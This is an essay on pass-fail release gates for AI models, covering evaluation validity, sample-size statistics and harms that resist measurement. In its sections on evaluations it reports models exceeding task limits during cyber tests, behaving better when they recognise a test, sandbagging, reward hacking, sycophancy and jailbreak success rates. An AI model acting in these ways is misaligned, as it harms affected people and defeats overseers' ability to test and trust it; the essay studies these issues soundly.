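# Pass-fail release gates for AI models, and harms that have no clean metric

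## What a release gate is and what harms it must judge

A release gate is a rule, fixed in advance, that keeps an AI model from its users until the model meets stated criteria. Software companies routinely use similar gates, in which an automated pipeline builds new code, tests it, and ships it only if the tests pass. In AI policy, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) uses the phrase "release gate regulation" for a scheme in which regulators decide, based on independent tests, whether a company may deploy a powerful model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that most risk management in the field is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into law.

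A release gate is the decision point at which one or more release criteria apply. Each criterion combines a measure, or a considered judgement where no measure exists, with a pass mark (the value that separates passing from failing) and a consequence of failing. Measures, such as the share of questions a model answers correctly, come from evaluations, which are systematic assessments of what a model can do, how it fails or what effects it may have. A criterion is binding when failing it stops the release and the developer cannot waive it at will.

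The timing of the pass mark matters because a team that already knows its results can always choose a mark that the model has met. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that in established risk management, an organisation first sets its criteria, then analyses the risk, then compares the risk with the criteria. If the risk is too high, the organisation adds safeguards and assesses again.

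### One chatbot update, from test to decision

Suppose a company wants to replace its public chatbot with a new version and sets four criteria before testing starts. It takes two pass marks from *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), which describes a working gate for a language-model application. That gate requires at least 95% of interactions to withstand harmful requests and prompt injections (planted instructions meant to hijack the model), and requires the application to keep track of context in at least 90% of long conversations. The company adds a criterion on private data and another that relies on human judgement. All the results below are invented.

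| Measure or judgement | Pass mark | Build 1 | Build 2 | Build 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile prompts handled safely, out of 1,000 | 95% | 96.2% | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| Long conversations with context kept, out of 400 | 90% | 93% | 92% | 92% |
| Leaks of another user's data in 500 conversations | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Three doctors read 200 health answers | none finds dangerous advice | none | none | none |
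| Decision | | block | block | release |

Build 1 fails because of a single leak, though it would have scored about 96% if the company had averaged the three measured results as percentages. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) proposes "hard block" rules, under which a critical safety failure or a prohibited use rules out a positive verdict, whatever the average. In *The Price of Correlated Tests*, the mathematician Pollanen (2026) makes the related point that a gate that requires, say, 15 passes out of 20 suits a set of noisy tests of one common quality, but a requirement that is mandatory in its own right needs a separate check.

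The engineers repair the leak and rerun every test, because fixing one problem can cause another. This repair has made the model worse at handling hostile prompts. Build 2 handles 948 of them safely, two fewer than the criterion requires. The launch date is close and 94.8% rounds to 95%, so a manager who could approve the build anyway probably would, which would make the criterion merely advisory. Nobody at this company has that power, so Build 2 is not released. Build 3 meets all four criteria and is released.

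Real gates often allow a third answer besides pass and fail. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines a deployment gate as a function that takes the verdicts of a set of tests, plus a figure for how much of the system those tests covered, and returns deploy, block or manual. A person handles cases where the verdicts are inconclusive or the coverage is thin. Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026), in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, describe a gate that an IT consulting firm uses on systems that answer questions from a client's documents. It has a fourth outcome, "not evaluable", and a rule that absent evidence can never lead to promotion. These extra outcomes are useful, but someone must still decide whether to release the model or hold it back.

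### Scores, reports, safety cases and monitoring

Several things resemble a gate, and a simple test tells them apart: does anything different happen when the result is bad?

A benchmark is a standardised test for comparing systems. A poor score lowers the developer's place in a ranking but usually has no other consequence. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely on pass-fail rates as their main or only metric. Those rates are based on whether single answers pass, whereas a release gate passes or fails the whole model. A benchmark can supply the measure for a gate's criterion, but someone has to add the pass mark and the consequence of failing.

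A published report has the same limit. A model card, the usual format, describes a model's purpose, training data, test results and safety features, but a company can print an alarming figure in one and release the model the same day. In the gate that Zeloni and colleagues built, operators set each metric to one of three modes: observe, review or block. A value that can stop a release in block mode is only reported in observe mode and doesn't affect the decision. A few critical failures, such as leaked secrets, block the release even if the metric is set to observe.

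A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Governments, companies and researchers have recommended using safety cases to inform deployment decisions. A safety case becomes part of a release gate when someone has the authority to reject the argument and a rejection stops the release. The practice is still new. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called such documents an "aspirational north star". Ziosi and colleagues warn that a safety case cannot rule out risks nobody has thought of, so a polished one may create false confidence.

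Monitoring after release can have real consequences, as when OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in 2025 because it flattered users. Unlike a gate, monitoring finds a fault only after users have encountered it.

Capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a developer says it needs stronger safeguards, have a different consequence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model Astra reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which led to a demand for stronger safeguards before release. Checkpoints can also come before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate controls for research, internal use and public release.

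### Hazard, harm and risk

A release gate exists to keep risk down, and "risk" has a settled meaning in safety engineering. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who write safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The guide splits that probability into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm.

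If a chatbot sometimes misstates the safe dose of a painkiller, that tendency is the hazard. Exposure depends on how many people ask about doses. The hazardous event is a wrong answer, though a user who reads the leaflet in the packet may still avoid harm. Severity ranges from a headache that lasts an hour longer to liver failure.

A test result usually covers one of these elements, the rate of wrong answers. Yu and colleagues show how much this leaves out, using figures for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. It refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity, so it failed about twice as often on the second kind. When they weighted each failure rate by how common such requests are in a large collection of real chats, they estimated about 1 failure per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hate, a much wider gap. Neither estimate accounts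 for severity, and one bad answer to a suicidal user may do more harm than many insults. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks in their review distinguish between levels of severity.

For the same reason, a pass mark alone is a poor measure of danger. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* describes its 95% mark as "near-zero tolerance" for failures of its safety filters. An application can meet that mark even if one hostile attempt in twenty succeeds. Whether this is close to zero harm depends on how many people attack the application and what they gain.

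The ISO/IEC definition of harm also leaves out much of what people fear from AI. A tenant rejected by a biased system has suffered no injury to health or property, and neither has a country whose election was manipulated. The European Union's AI Act uses a broader definition of systemic risk, which includes negative effects on health, safety, fundamental rights and "the society as a whole". *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) adopts this definition. Release decisions about general-purpose models need a similarly broad definition of harm: damage to people's health, property, rights or standing, or to the things they hold in common.

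### Two ways to decide wrongly

A gate can release a model that is worse than the criterion allows (a false pass) or stop one that is good enough (a false block). Both errors are possible because a criterion concerns how the model will behave in use, while the test covers only a sample of that behaviour. In the invented example, build 2 failed and build 3 passed, but their results differed by only eleven prompts out of 1,000, a gap that chance alone could easily produce. Releasing build 3 was a false pass if it would stop only 94% of the public's hostile prompts, and blocking build 2 was a false block if it would have stopped 96%.

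Making a gate stricter generally reduces false passes but increases false blocks. Pollanen describes a hypothetical team with 500 candidate versions of a model, about 10 of them acceptable, and a suite of 12 imperfect tests. If the team requires a pass on all 12, it will clear 0.4 bad versions on average, but only 62% of the good ones. Requiring only 11 passes raises those figures to 2.3 and 86%. A false pass harms users, while a false block costs the developer money and deprives the people whom the model would have helped.

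A developer can learn from either error only if it eventually finds out that it made one. Wrong painkiller doses put people in hospital, and an investigator can read the chat logs, but other harms leave much less evidence.

### Group-level, diffuse and collective harm

Group-level harm falls on a social group, either because a system treats its members worse or because of how it portrays them. Suppose landlords use a chatbot to rank rental applications, and it places people whose names are common in one ethnic minority a little lower. Each rejected applicant can find an ordinary explanation, such as a better-paid rival. The pattern appears only when someone compares many decisions and knows each applicant's group.

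Diffuse harm consists of effects on very many people, each too small to notice or prove alone. A chatbot that agrees slightly too readily might make millions of users a little more confident in decisions about money or health that they would otherwise have reconsidered.

Collective harm is damage to something people share, and is more than the sum of individual injuries. If convincing fake photographs become common, people start to doubt real ones. Someone who has never seen a fake loses too, because her insurer no longer trusts a real photograph of the dent in her car. Uuk and colleagues cite research in which fake online content lowers trust in general without directly harming any one person.

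The categories overlap. A chatbot whose answers lean very slightly towards one candidate in an election could cause harm that is both diffuse and collective. It is diffuse because no reader's opinion moves far enough for the reader to notice, and collective because the election result binds everyone, including people who have never used a chatbot. If 20 million voters use the chatbot and one in 2,000 changes their vote, that is 10,000 votes, enough to settle a close race. The developer could try to detect the effect before release with an experiment in which half the participants use the slanted version. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, an 80% chance of detecting so small a shift would require about 16 million people in each half, or 32 million in total, which is more than the number of voters who use the chatbot.

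The central difficulty is that a gate must return a yes or a no, but many of these harms cannot be counted and compared with a pass mark, or traced to one model. In the 86 academic works that Uuk and colleagues reviewed, large-scale harms to society seldom have a single source and tend to build up over time. Recurring obstacles include difficulty perceiving the harm and unclear responsibility for it. The review records what scholars have written and does not test whether the harms occur, so it is better evidence that they are hard to measure than of how large they are. Ziosi and colleagues, writing about risk management, reach a similar view. Discrimination and human rights violations are hard to estimate even on rough qualitative scales, and there is no agreed method for adding them to the economic damage from a cyberattack, or for deciding whether one unacceptable risk should fail an otherwise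 acceptable model.

Tracing a harm to its cause is no easier. If trust in photographs falls in a year when five companies release image generators, it is unclear which release a gate should have stopped. A developer can avoid this question by judging only marginal risk, the risk that its release adds to a baseline such as the models already on the market. But each release can raise the baseline for the next. If ten successive releases each raise a risk by 3% and every gate allows an increase of up to 5%, all ten pass, and the risk ends up about a third higher than it began. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic.

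Leaving such harms out of the gate is also a decision, though it may not look like one. The rule that missing evidence can never count as a pass protects users only where somebody has written a criterion that requires the evidence. The invented chatbot met four criteria, but none of them concerned elections, flattery or the ranking of tenants, so it was released without being examined on any of the three.

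## What an evaluation must satisfy before it can decide a release

A criterion on elections or flattery would have helped the invented chatbot's users only if some evaluation could support it. Many evaluations can show engineers where to look next but are too weak to justify stopping or approving a launch. Measurement theory, safety engineering and the developers' own rules together suggest eight conditions that an evaluation should meet before a company lets it decide a release.

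### It measures what it is named after

Testers can't observe honesty, fairness or dangerousness directly, so they measure something observable instead. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Jacobs (2021), in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, gives the example of a hiring tool that uses past salary to measure employee quality. If employers have paid women less than men, the tool rates women as worse employees.

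AI tests can fail in the same way. Suppose a developer defines its model's "safety score" as the share of hostile requests the model refuses. A model that refuses everything gets 100%, even though it turns away a parent whose child has just swallowed bleach.

People sometimes disagree about what a criterion's name means. One person expects a fair system to treat everyone alike, while another expects it to make up for past disadvantage. A fairness criterion enforces one of several definitions, and Jacobs warns that the label "fair" can then worsen the inequities that a narrow definition ignores. A company can avoid some of this trouble by naming a criterion after what it counts, such as "refuses 95% of these 1,000 requests", instead of calling it "safe".

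### A stated chain connects the result to a harm

A test result such as an error rate shows at most a hazard, so testers need to set out the steps by which that hazard could lead to harm. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) looked for these steps in 791 measures of fairness, privacy, transparency and other ethical qualities from 257 computing papers. They found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one component, such as the model or its training data, to harm that users later experienced. One of the measures, the HONEST score, is the share of a model's completions that contain offensive content. A high score indicates a hazard but doesn't show who reads those completions or what happens to those readers. The researchers stopped collecting papers in early 2024, so they may have missed better recent work.

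Not every test can be required to have evidence from actual harm, because that could mean waiting for a biological attack. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, uses threat models, which are written accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm. The threat model for biological weapons is roughly that the model helps a novice acquire materials and fix failed laboratory work, the novice succeeds where he would otherwise have given up, and attacks become more likely. A critic can then dispute one of these steps, for example by arguing that written advice doesn't replace laboratory practice. A general virology quiz fails this condition if it comes with no explanation of how the knowledge it tests would help an attacker.

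### It draws out the model's full ability

A public chatbot may refuse to explain how to break into a server even though it could. Testers who record its refusals as inability have measured the wrong thing, because a user who gets around the refusals can still draw on that ability. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best supporting software available. If the company plans to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make it up), testers should also try giving it extra training, because an attacker could do the same. OpenAI still treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users may later find better methods.

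A realistic evaluation can be dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents internet access in a cybersecurity evaluation because a real attacker would have it. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and then tightened its controls on internet access, as it describes in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The tighter controls make testing safer, but a model tested with fewer tools than an attacker would give it may score below its real ability.

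Measuring a model's full ability matters most when a developer wants to treat a low score as evidence of safety. An easy test can rule out danger because it checks for something that any dangerous model would need. If a model can't find the fault in a simple laboratory procedure, even with every available aid, it can't guide a novice through a hard one. A model that finds the fault may still lack everything else an attacker needs, so a high score on an easy test rarely shows that a model is dangerous.

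Suppose, for illustration, that one new model in ten is dangerous, and that 99% of dangerous models and 90% of harmless ones solve an easy exercise. A model that fails the exercise then has about a 1% chance of being dangerous, down from 10%, while solving it raises the chance only to about 11%. Failure is therefore much stronger evidence than success, but only if the testing is done well. If poor methods caused one dangerous model in ten to fail, failure would be as common among dangerous models as among harmless ones, and a model that failed would still have a 10% chance of being dangerous.

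Easy tests also become less useful as models improve, because hardly any model fails them. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model METR had previously tested had failed, and METR could not set the bound. METR still thought the model was unlikely to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but wanted more time, tests and information to be more confident.

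OpenAI's procedure has the same asymmetry. If a model stays below preset thresholds on automated tests, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks the dangerous ability. If the model exceeds them, the group can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack by human experts. The company can also act before it has proof of danger. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company tightened its controls on Astra because it could not rule out the highest danger level.

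### The test has not leaked into training

A model that was trained on the test questions can answer them from memory. Suppose a developer checks its chatbot against 500 hostile prompts that have been on a public website for two years. The model may have learned to refuse those prompts and few others, which leads to a false pass. Leaked questions about dangerous knowledge make the model look more capable than it is, which can instead lead to a false block.

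Evaluators usually protect test items by keeping them secret. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking models, does this for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the items are any good.

### Somebody else can repeat it

If only the developer can produce a result, everyone else has to take the developer's word for it. Outside review helps less than it may appear to. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a small number of its own tests over ten business days. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final text. In November, METR (2026) again combined its own testing,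 this time of Mythos 5.2, with information from Anthropic.

METR discloses all of this, and its judgement is useful. But if Anthropic had miscalculated the 212 scores, METR's conclusion would probably have reflected the error. To meet the condition, a second team needs the same version of the model, the same settings and the test items, and it should get the same pass or fail result. A developer can allow this without making the items public by sharing them with one outside tester under a confidentiality agreement.

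### The model behaves the same when it suspects a test

Recent models often recognise evaluations, and this can change their behaviour. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, internal readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in roughly 40% of transcripts, up from about a third for several earlier models. The LessWrong user cheema objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that the company published almost nothing on whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness may be more common than the company believes.

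A good test result can support opposite conclusions about whether to release a model. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in AISI's tests, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether the improvement came from better training or awareness of being tested. Improvement from better training is a reason to release a model, but a model that behaved better because it was aware of being tested may behave worse after release.

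A model could pass a release gate only because it recognised some of the tests. Suppose the gate allows misconduct in at most 3% of runs, and a model misbehaves in 2% and passes. But it recognised the test in 40% of the runs and never misbehaved in those, so its rate in the remaining runs was 3.3%, above the limit. A developer could look for this by comparing the two sets of runs, although the scenarios that look fake may also differ in other ways.

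A developer could rely on tests that its model recognizes as tests if it could show that the model acts the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. In tests of dangerous abilities, the worry is that a model will underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI plans to respond to sandbagging by finding a testing method that overcomes it, or else by assuming a cautiously high level of ability.

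### The pass mark was fixed before the result

Many evaluations have no pass mark. Rismani and colleagues found an explicit criterion for only 213 of their 791 measures, and few of those came with any discussion of where the mark should be set. Companies' safety policies have a similar gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 of them, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable definition. The grades cover written commitments, so a company's actual practice could be better.

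Anthropic's biology tests show how a company can measure a lot without saying what would count as failure. Graders estimated that expert teams who used Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without it, compared with 8.4 days for another Anthropic model, yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its higher biological threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have changed it. Anthropic had reached the same conclusion about the previous version "with some uncertainty" (*System Card*, 2026).

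OpenAI sets pass marks for its automated tests in advance but bases the final decision on all the evidence, including doubts about the tests. One argument for leaving room for judgement is that a rigid rule would force the company to act on a number it knew to be faulty. The danger is that a company will tend to raise doubts when it dislikes a result. It could guard against this by allowing judgement alone to overturn a pass, but requiring a corrected test before overturning a failure.

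Companies can also change their pass marks between releases. Anthropic revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons in August 2026, and publicly listed the changes. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. Unless a company publishes its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has improved its pass marks or weakened them.

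### The developer can act on a failure

A failed test should lead to an action the developer can take, such as repairing the model, adding safeguards or restricting who gets it. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5.1 was for the public and had stronger safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 was for vetted users.

A rule that no jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards) may ever succeed fails this condition. In a November 2026 contest run by Gray Swan, attackers broke the most resistant of 24 models in 0.3% of attempts and the least resistant in 11.4%, so the rule would have failed all 24. A company that adopted it would have to stop releasing models or, more likely, start granting exceptions. Still, the lack of a known fix doesn't justify releasing a dangerous model, because the developer can keep it off the market.

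### OpenAI's rule that a tracked risk must be measurable

OpenAI tracks a dangerous capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable". Tracking means testing for the capability at each covered release and preparing safeguards. A risk is measurable if OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for severe harm. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The three areas that qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI.

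The measurability requirement keeps gates enforceable. If OpenAI promised to block any model with an "unacceptable" influence on society but could not measure that influence, managers could declare every model acceptable, opponents of a release could declare every model unacceptable, and nobody could prove either side wrong. When OpenAI announced the criteria, it said it already had mature evaluations for the tracked areas, so a bad result there can at least embarrass the company.

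The drawback is that the gate's coverage depends on how well dangers can be measured as well as on how large they are. A company subject to the gate also decides how much to spend on learning to measure what the gate leaves out. The omissions could be large. Rismani and colleagues classed 205 of their measures as relating to harm to society at large. All of these concerned either people's understanding of AI systems or the systems' use of energy and other resources, and none covered political, cultural or socio-economic harm.

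Critics questioned the framework's coverage when it came out. Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised its clearer categories while others were concerned, and Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, complained that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key risk areas. OpenAI excluded persuasion, saying only that it did not fit the criteria, without singling out measurability. Better measurement might not have brought it back, because slow damage to public debate may be neither instantaneous nor irremediable and is hard to express in deaths or dollars.

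OpenAI puts some risks that it can't yet measure rigorously in its "Research Categories" and commits to developing better tests for them. These risks include sandbagging and a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards. OpenAI's approach to sandbagging is the most useful part, because doubt about the measurement leads to more caution instead of an exemption.

It makes sense to require measurability of a criterion that blocks a release automatically, but not of every risk a gate considers, since a gate can also use human judgement, as the invented chatbot's gate did with its three doctors. OpenAI may yet change the rule. In May 2026 the company still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026), but by August it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

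### Goodhart's law and training towards the gate

An evaluation that meets all these conditions may stop meeting them once developers start working to pass it. This is Goodhart's law, which Jacobs quotes as "when a measure becomes a target it ceases to be a good measure". Education researchers know the same effect from schools, where high-stakes exams lead to teaching to the test.

Suppose a build handles 900 of 1,000 hostile prompts safely, and the gate requires 950. The developers could make the model better at recognising malicious intent, which would also protect users from new attacks. Or they could train it on the 100 prompts it got wrong until it refuses those and close copies of them. The score might then rise to 99% while new attacks succeed as often as before. The second approach usually takes less work, and either one can get the build through the gate.

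Even if nobody cheats, a team that tries twenty training recipes and keeps the one with the best score will partly be selecting for quirks of the test. A model may also learn to recognise evaluations if developers reward good conduct mainly in situations that resemble them.

AI agents can themselves exploit the measures used to evaluate them. Gray Swan records how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, which is known as reward hacking. Its November 2026 results ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. A test that counts completed tasks will overrate an agent that cheats, unless someone checks how the agent did the work.

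Training towards a gate is acceptable if the improvement carries over to tests that played no part in training, since a gate exists partly to make developers improve their models. A company can check this by keeping a second set of prompts away from the training team and comparing the scores. If the model gets 99% on the familiar set and 91% on the fresh one, the gate should use 91%. The fresh set becomes less useful each time developers study the model's failures on it and fix them, so someone has to keep paying for new tests.

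### Which evaluations can block a release now

The main families of evaluation meet these conditions to very different degrees. The verdicts below apply to good examples of each family.

| Family | In its favour | Against it | Use at a gate now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Developers state how the ability leads to harm, and testers can switch off refusals | Tasks become too easy; models may underperform on purpose; thresholds are often vague | Can block until the developer rules the danger out or has adequate safeguards |
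| Jailbreak resistance | Outsiders can run the same private attacks on many models, and developers can repair weaknesses | Attackers improve, and old attacks become training material | Can block |
| Behaviour of agents under restrictions | A recorded breach is direct evidence, and others can check the logs | The model may behave well because it recognises a test | A serious breach can block; a clean record can only inform |
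| Factual error | Many answers are easy to check, and the test is easy to repeat | Harm depends on the subject and on what users do with the answer; public questions leak | Can block a product with a narrow use; informs decisions on a general model |
| Performance gaps between groups | Clear measures exist, some with pass marks | Definitions of fairness conflict, and most measures stop at the model or its output | Can block a specified use; informs decisions on a general model |
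| Sycophancy | Testers can change the user's stated opinion and see whether the answer changes | The line between tact and flattery is unclear, and there is no accepted pass mark | Informs; a developer may choose to block a sharp rise |
| Societal effects | Experiments and surveys can detect some effects | Few measures exist, effects appear late, and many models contribute | Informs |

Tests of dangerous capability are useful mainly because a developer can act on an inconclusive result. It can add safeguards, restrict access or wait without proof that the model is dangerous. Jailbreak tests then show whether the safeguards work. In Gray Swan's tests, a single attempt to get help with biological weapons had a 2.9% chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least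 once within about 24 tries against the first model and 11 against the second. A sensible pass mark therefore depends on how quickly the developer spots and bans someone who keeps trying.

When evaluators test agents, a bad result is more informative than a clean one. Nine test runs showed that Mythos 5 would sometimes exceed its limits, whereas 43 clean runs could have meant either that the model was well behaved or that it recognised the test. Evaluators also need to look at more than whether the agent finished its task, because an agent that did so with a password it was told not to use would pass a test of outcomes alone. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) recommend release gates that also use measures of the process, such as how often an agent violates its constraints.

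Factual errors and gaps between groups are much stronger grounds for blocking a release when the developer knows what the system is for. If an assistant calculates drug doses for nurses, a wrong answer could easily reach a patient, and a pharmacist can help set the pass mark. For a general chatbot, the same error rate combines mistakes about drug doses with mistakes about football scores. Fairness measures also require a specific decision, such as who gets a loan. Rismani and colleagues mention a common rule of thumb that the selection rate for a disadvantaged group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most advantaged group, but it is unclear how to apply that rule to a model that writes poems and plans holidays.

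Sycophancy is easy to count, but nobody has established what rate would be harmless, so it is hard to judge a result such as the 17.0% that Gray Swan gives Gemini 4 Hydrogen. A developer can avoid part of this problem by comparing each update with the previous version and refusing to ship one that flatters users much more. Evaluations of societal effects seldom allow such a comparison, because the effects are very hard to detect and to trace to one model. These evaluations can give the people who decide on a release a reason to hesitate, but they can't yet provide a pass mark.

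## Setting the pass mark: sample sizes and two kinds of error

An evaluation sound enough to block a release still produces only a score, and someone must decide which scores pass. In the simplest case, each trial either succeeds or fails, so they must choose how many trials to run and how many failures to allow. The test only estimates the model's true failure rate, which is the share of trials that would fail if testing never stopped.

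### What a clean test supports

A model that fails one trial in a hundred has a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting through 300 independent trials without a failure. A worse model has a smaller chance. So if testers run 300 trials and find no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 1%. This means that a model with a rate of 1% or more would fail at least once in at least 95% of such tests. The chance that this particular model's rate is below 1% isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how likely the model was to be bad before testing.

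If a model completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. For 1 in a billion, aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, they need about 3 billion. At one trial a second, 30,000 trials take about eight hours and 3 billion take about 95 years.

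*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to eight public test suites. AdvBench, a popular set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to rule out a 1% failure rate, but a model that fails once in 1,000 trials would get a perfect score on it 59% of the time. Kaur takes 100,000 trials as the most a developer could realistically run, and a model that fails once in 100,000 would pass all of them 37% of the time. For failures that rare, Kaur recommends that the field stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence.

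### Allowing a few failures

A gate that requires a perfect score blocks many good models. Suppose a company considers a true failure rate of 0.2% good enough and 1% too high, and runs 500 trials. A model with a 0.2% failure rate will fail once on average, so requiring zero failures would block it 63% of the time.

The company decides to allow two failures. The chance of exactly k failures in n independent trials is C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where p is the chance that any one trial fails and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k trials fail. For the good model, this gives 36.8% for no failures, 36.8% for one and 18.4% for two. These add up to 92%, so the gate wrongly blocks the good model about 8% of the time. For the bad model, the same three chances are 0.66%, 3.32% and 8.36%, so the gate wrongly passes the bad model about 12% of the time.

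| Failures allowed in 500 trials | Good model (0.2%) wrongly blocked | Bad model (1%) wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 26% | 4% |
| 2 | 8% | 12% |
| 3 | 2% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.06% | 62% |

With 500 trials, the company can reduce one error only by increasing the other. If it wants to claim with 95% confidence that a passing model's failure rate is below 1%, it can allow at most one failure. More trials reduce both errors. With 920 trials and up to four failures allowed, the chance of each error falls below 5%.

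How to balance the two errors depends on how much harm each one does. Under Kaur's rule, a developer should release a model only if the odds that it is unsafe are lower than the harm from a needless delay divided by the harm from an unsafe release. A regulator who thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and who starts from even odds, needs evidence that lowers those odds a hundredfold. If an unsafe model fails 1% of the time and a safe one 0.5%, that takes 915 trials without a failure. If the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, it takes 92,097. Somebody has to choose the ratio of harms before doing this simple calculation, and that choice is a value judgement.

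### Second chances and long lists of gates

The bad model's 12% chance of passing applies to a single test. If the company may test it up to five times and release it after the first pass, the chance rises to 1 − (1 − 0.123)⁵, or about 48%. This can happen without anyone cheating, because an engineer who sees three failures may sincerely believe that the run was unlucky, and will sometimes be right. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, notes that scores from two tests of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

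Adding the runs together fixes this. Five runs make 2,500 trials, and the same proportion allows ten failures. The bad model then passes less than 0.1% of the time, and the gate blocks the good one only about 1% of the time. The count should restart when engineers have really repaired a model, as they had with build 3 of the invented chatbot, but a company could also make a trivial change and claim another attempt. If it had to publish the number of attempts, outsiders could at least ask about them.

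Retesting gives bad models extra chances to pass. Using many gates creates the opposite problem, because an error at any one of them can block a good model. If a good model faces 20 independent gates, each with a 5% chance of wrongly blocking it, it has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of passing them all and a 64% chance of failing at least one. That 64% would be lower if the gates tended to fail the same models.

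A company might respond by loosening every gate, but running more trials is safer. If each of the 20 gates were the 500-trial test, each would have to allow five failures for the good model to clear them all at least 95% of the time. Each gate would then pass a bad model, one with a 1% failure rate, 62% of the time. The other 19 gates may not catch it, just as the invented chatbot's other three criteria missed the leak in build 1. With about 1,600 trials per gate and nine failures allowed, the good model still clears all 20 at least 95% of the time, and each gate passes the bad model less than 5% of the time.

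### When test prompts differ from real use

These calculations treat test prompts as independent random draws from the requests users will send. If developers write the prompts themselves, a run with no failures is evidence of a low failure rate only on similar prompts. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and a similar suite to 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The suites may resemble real attacks more closely, since attacks also differ from ordinary use, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of attacks to check them against.

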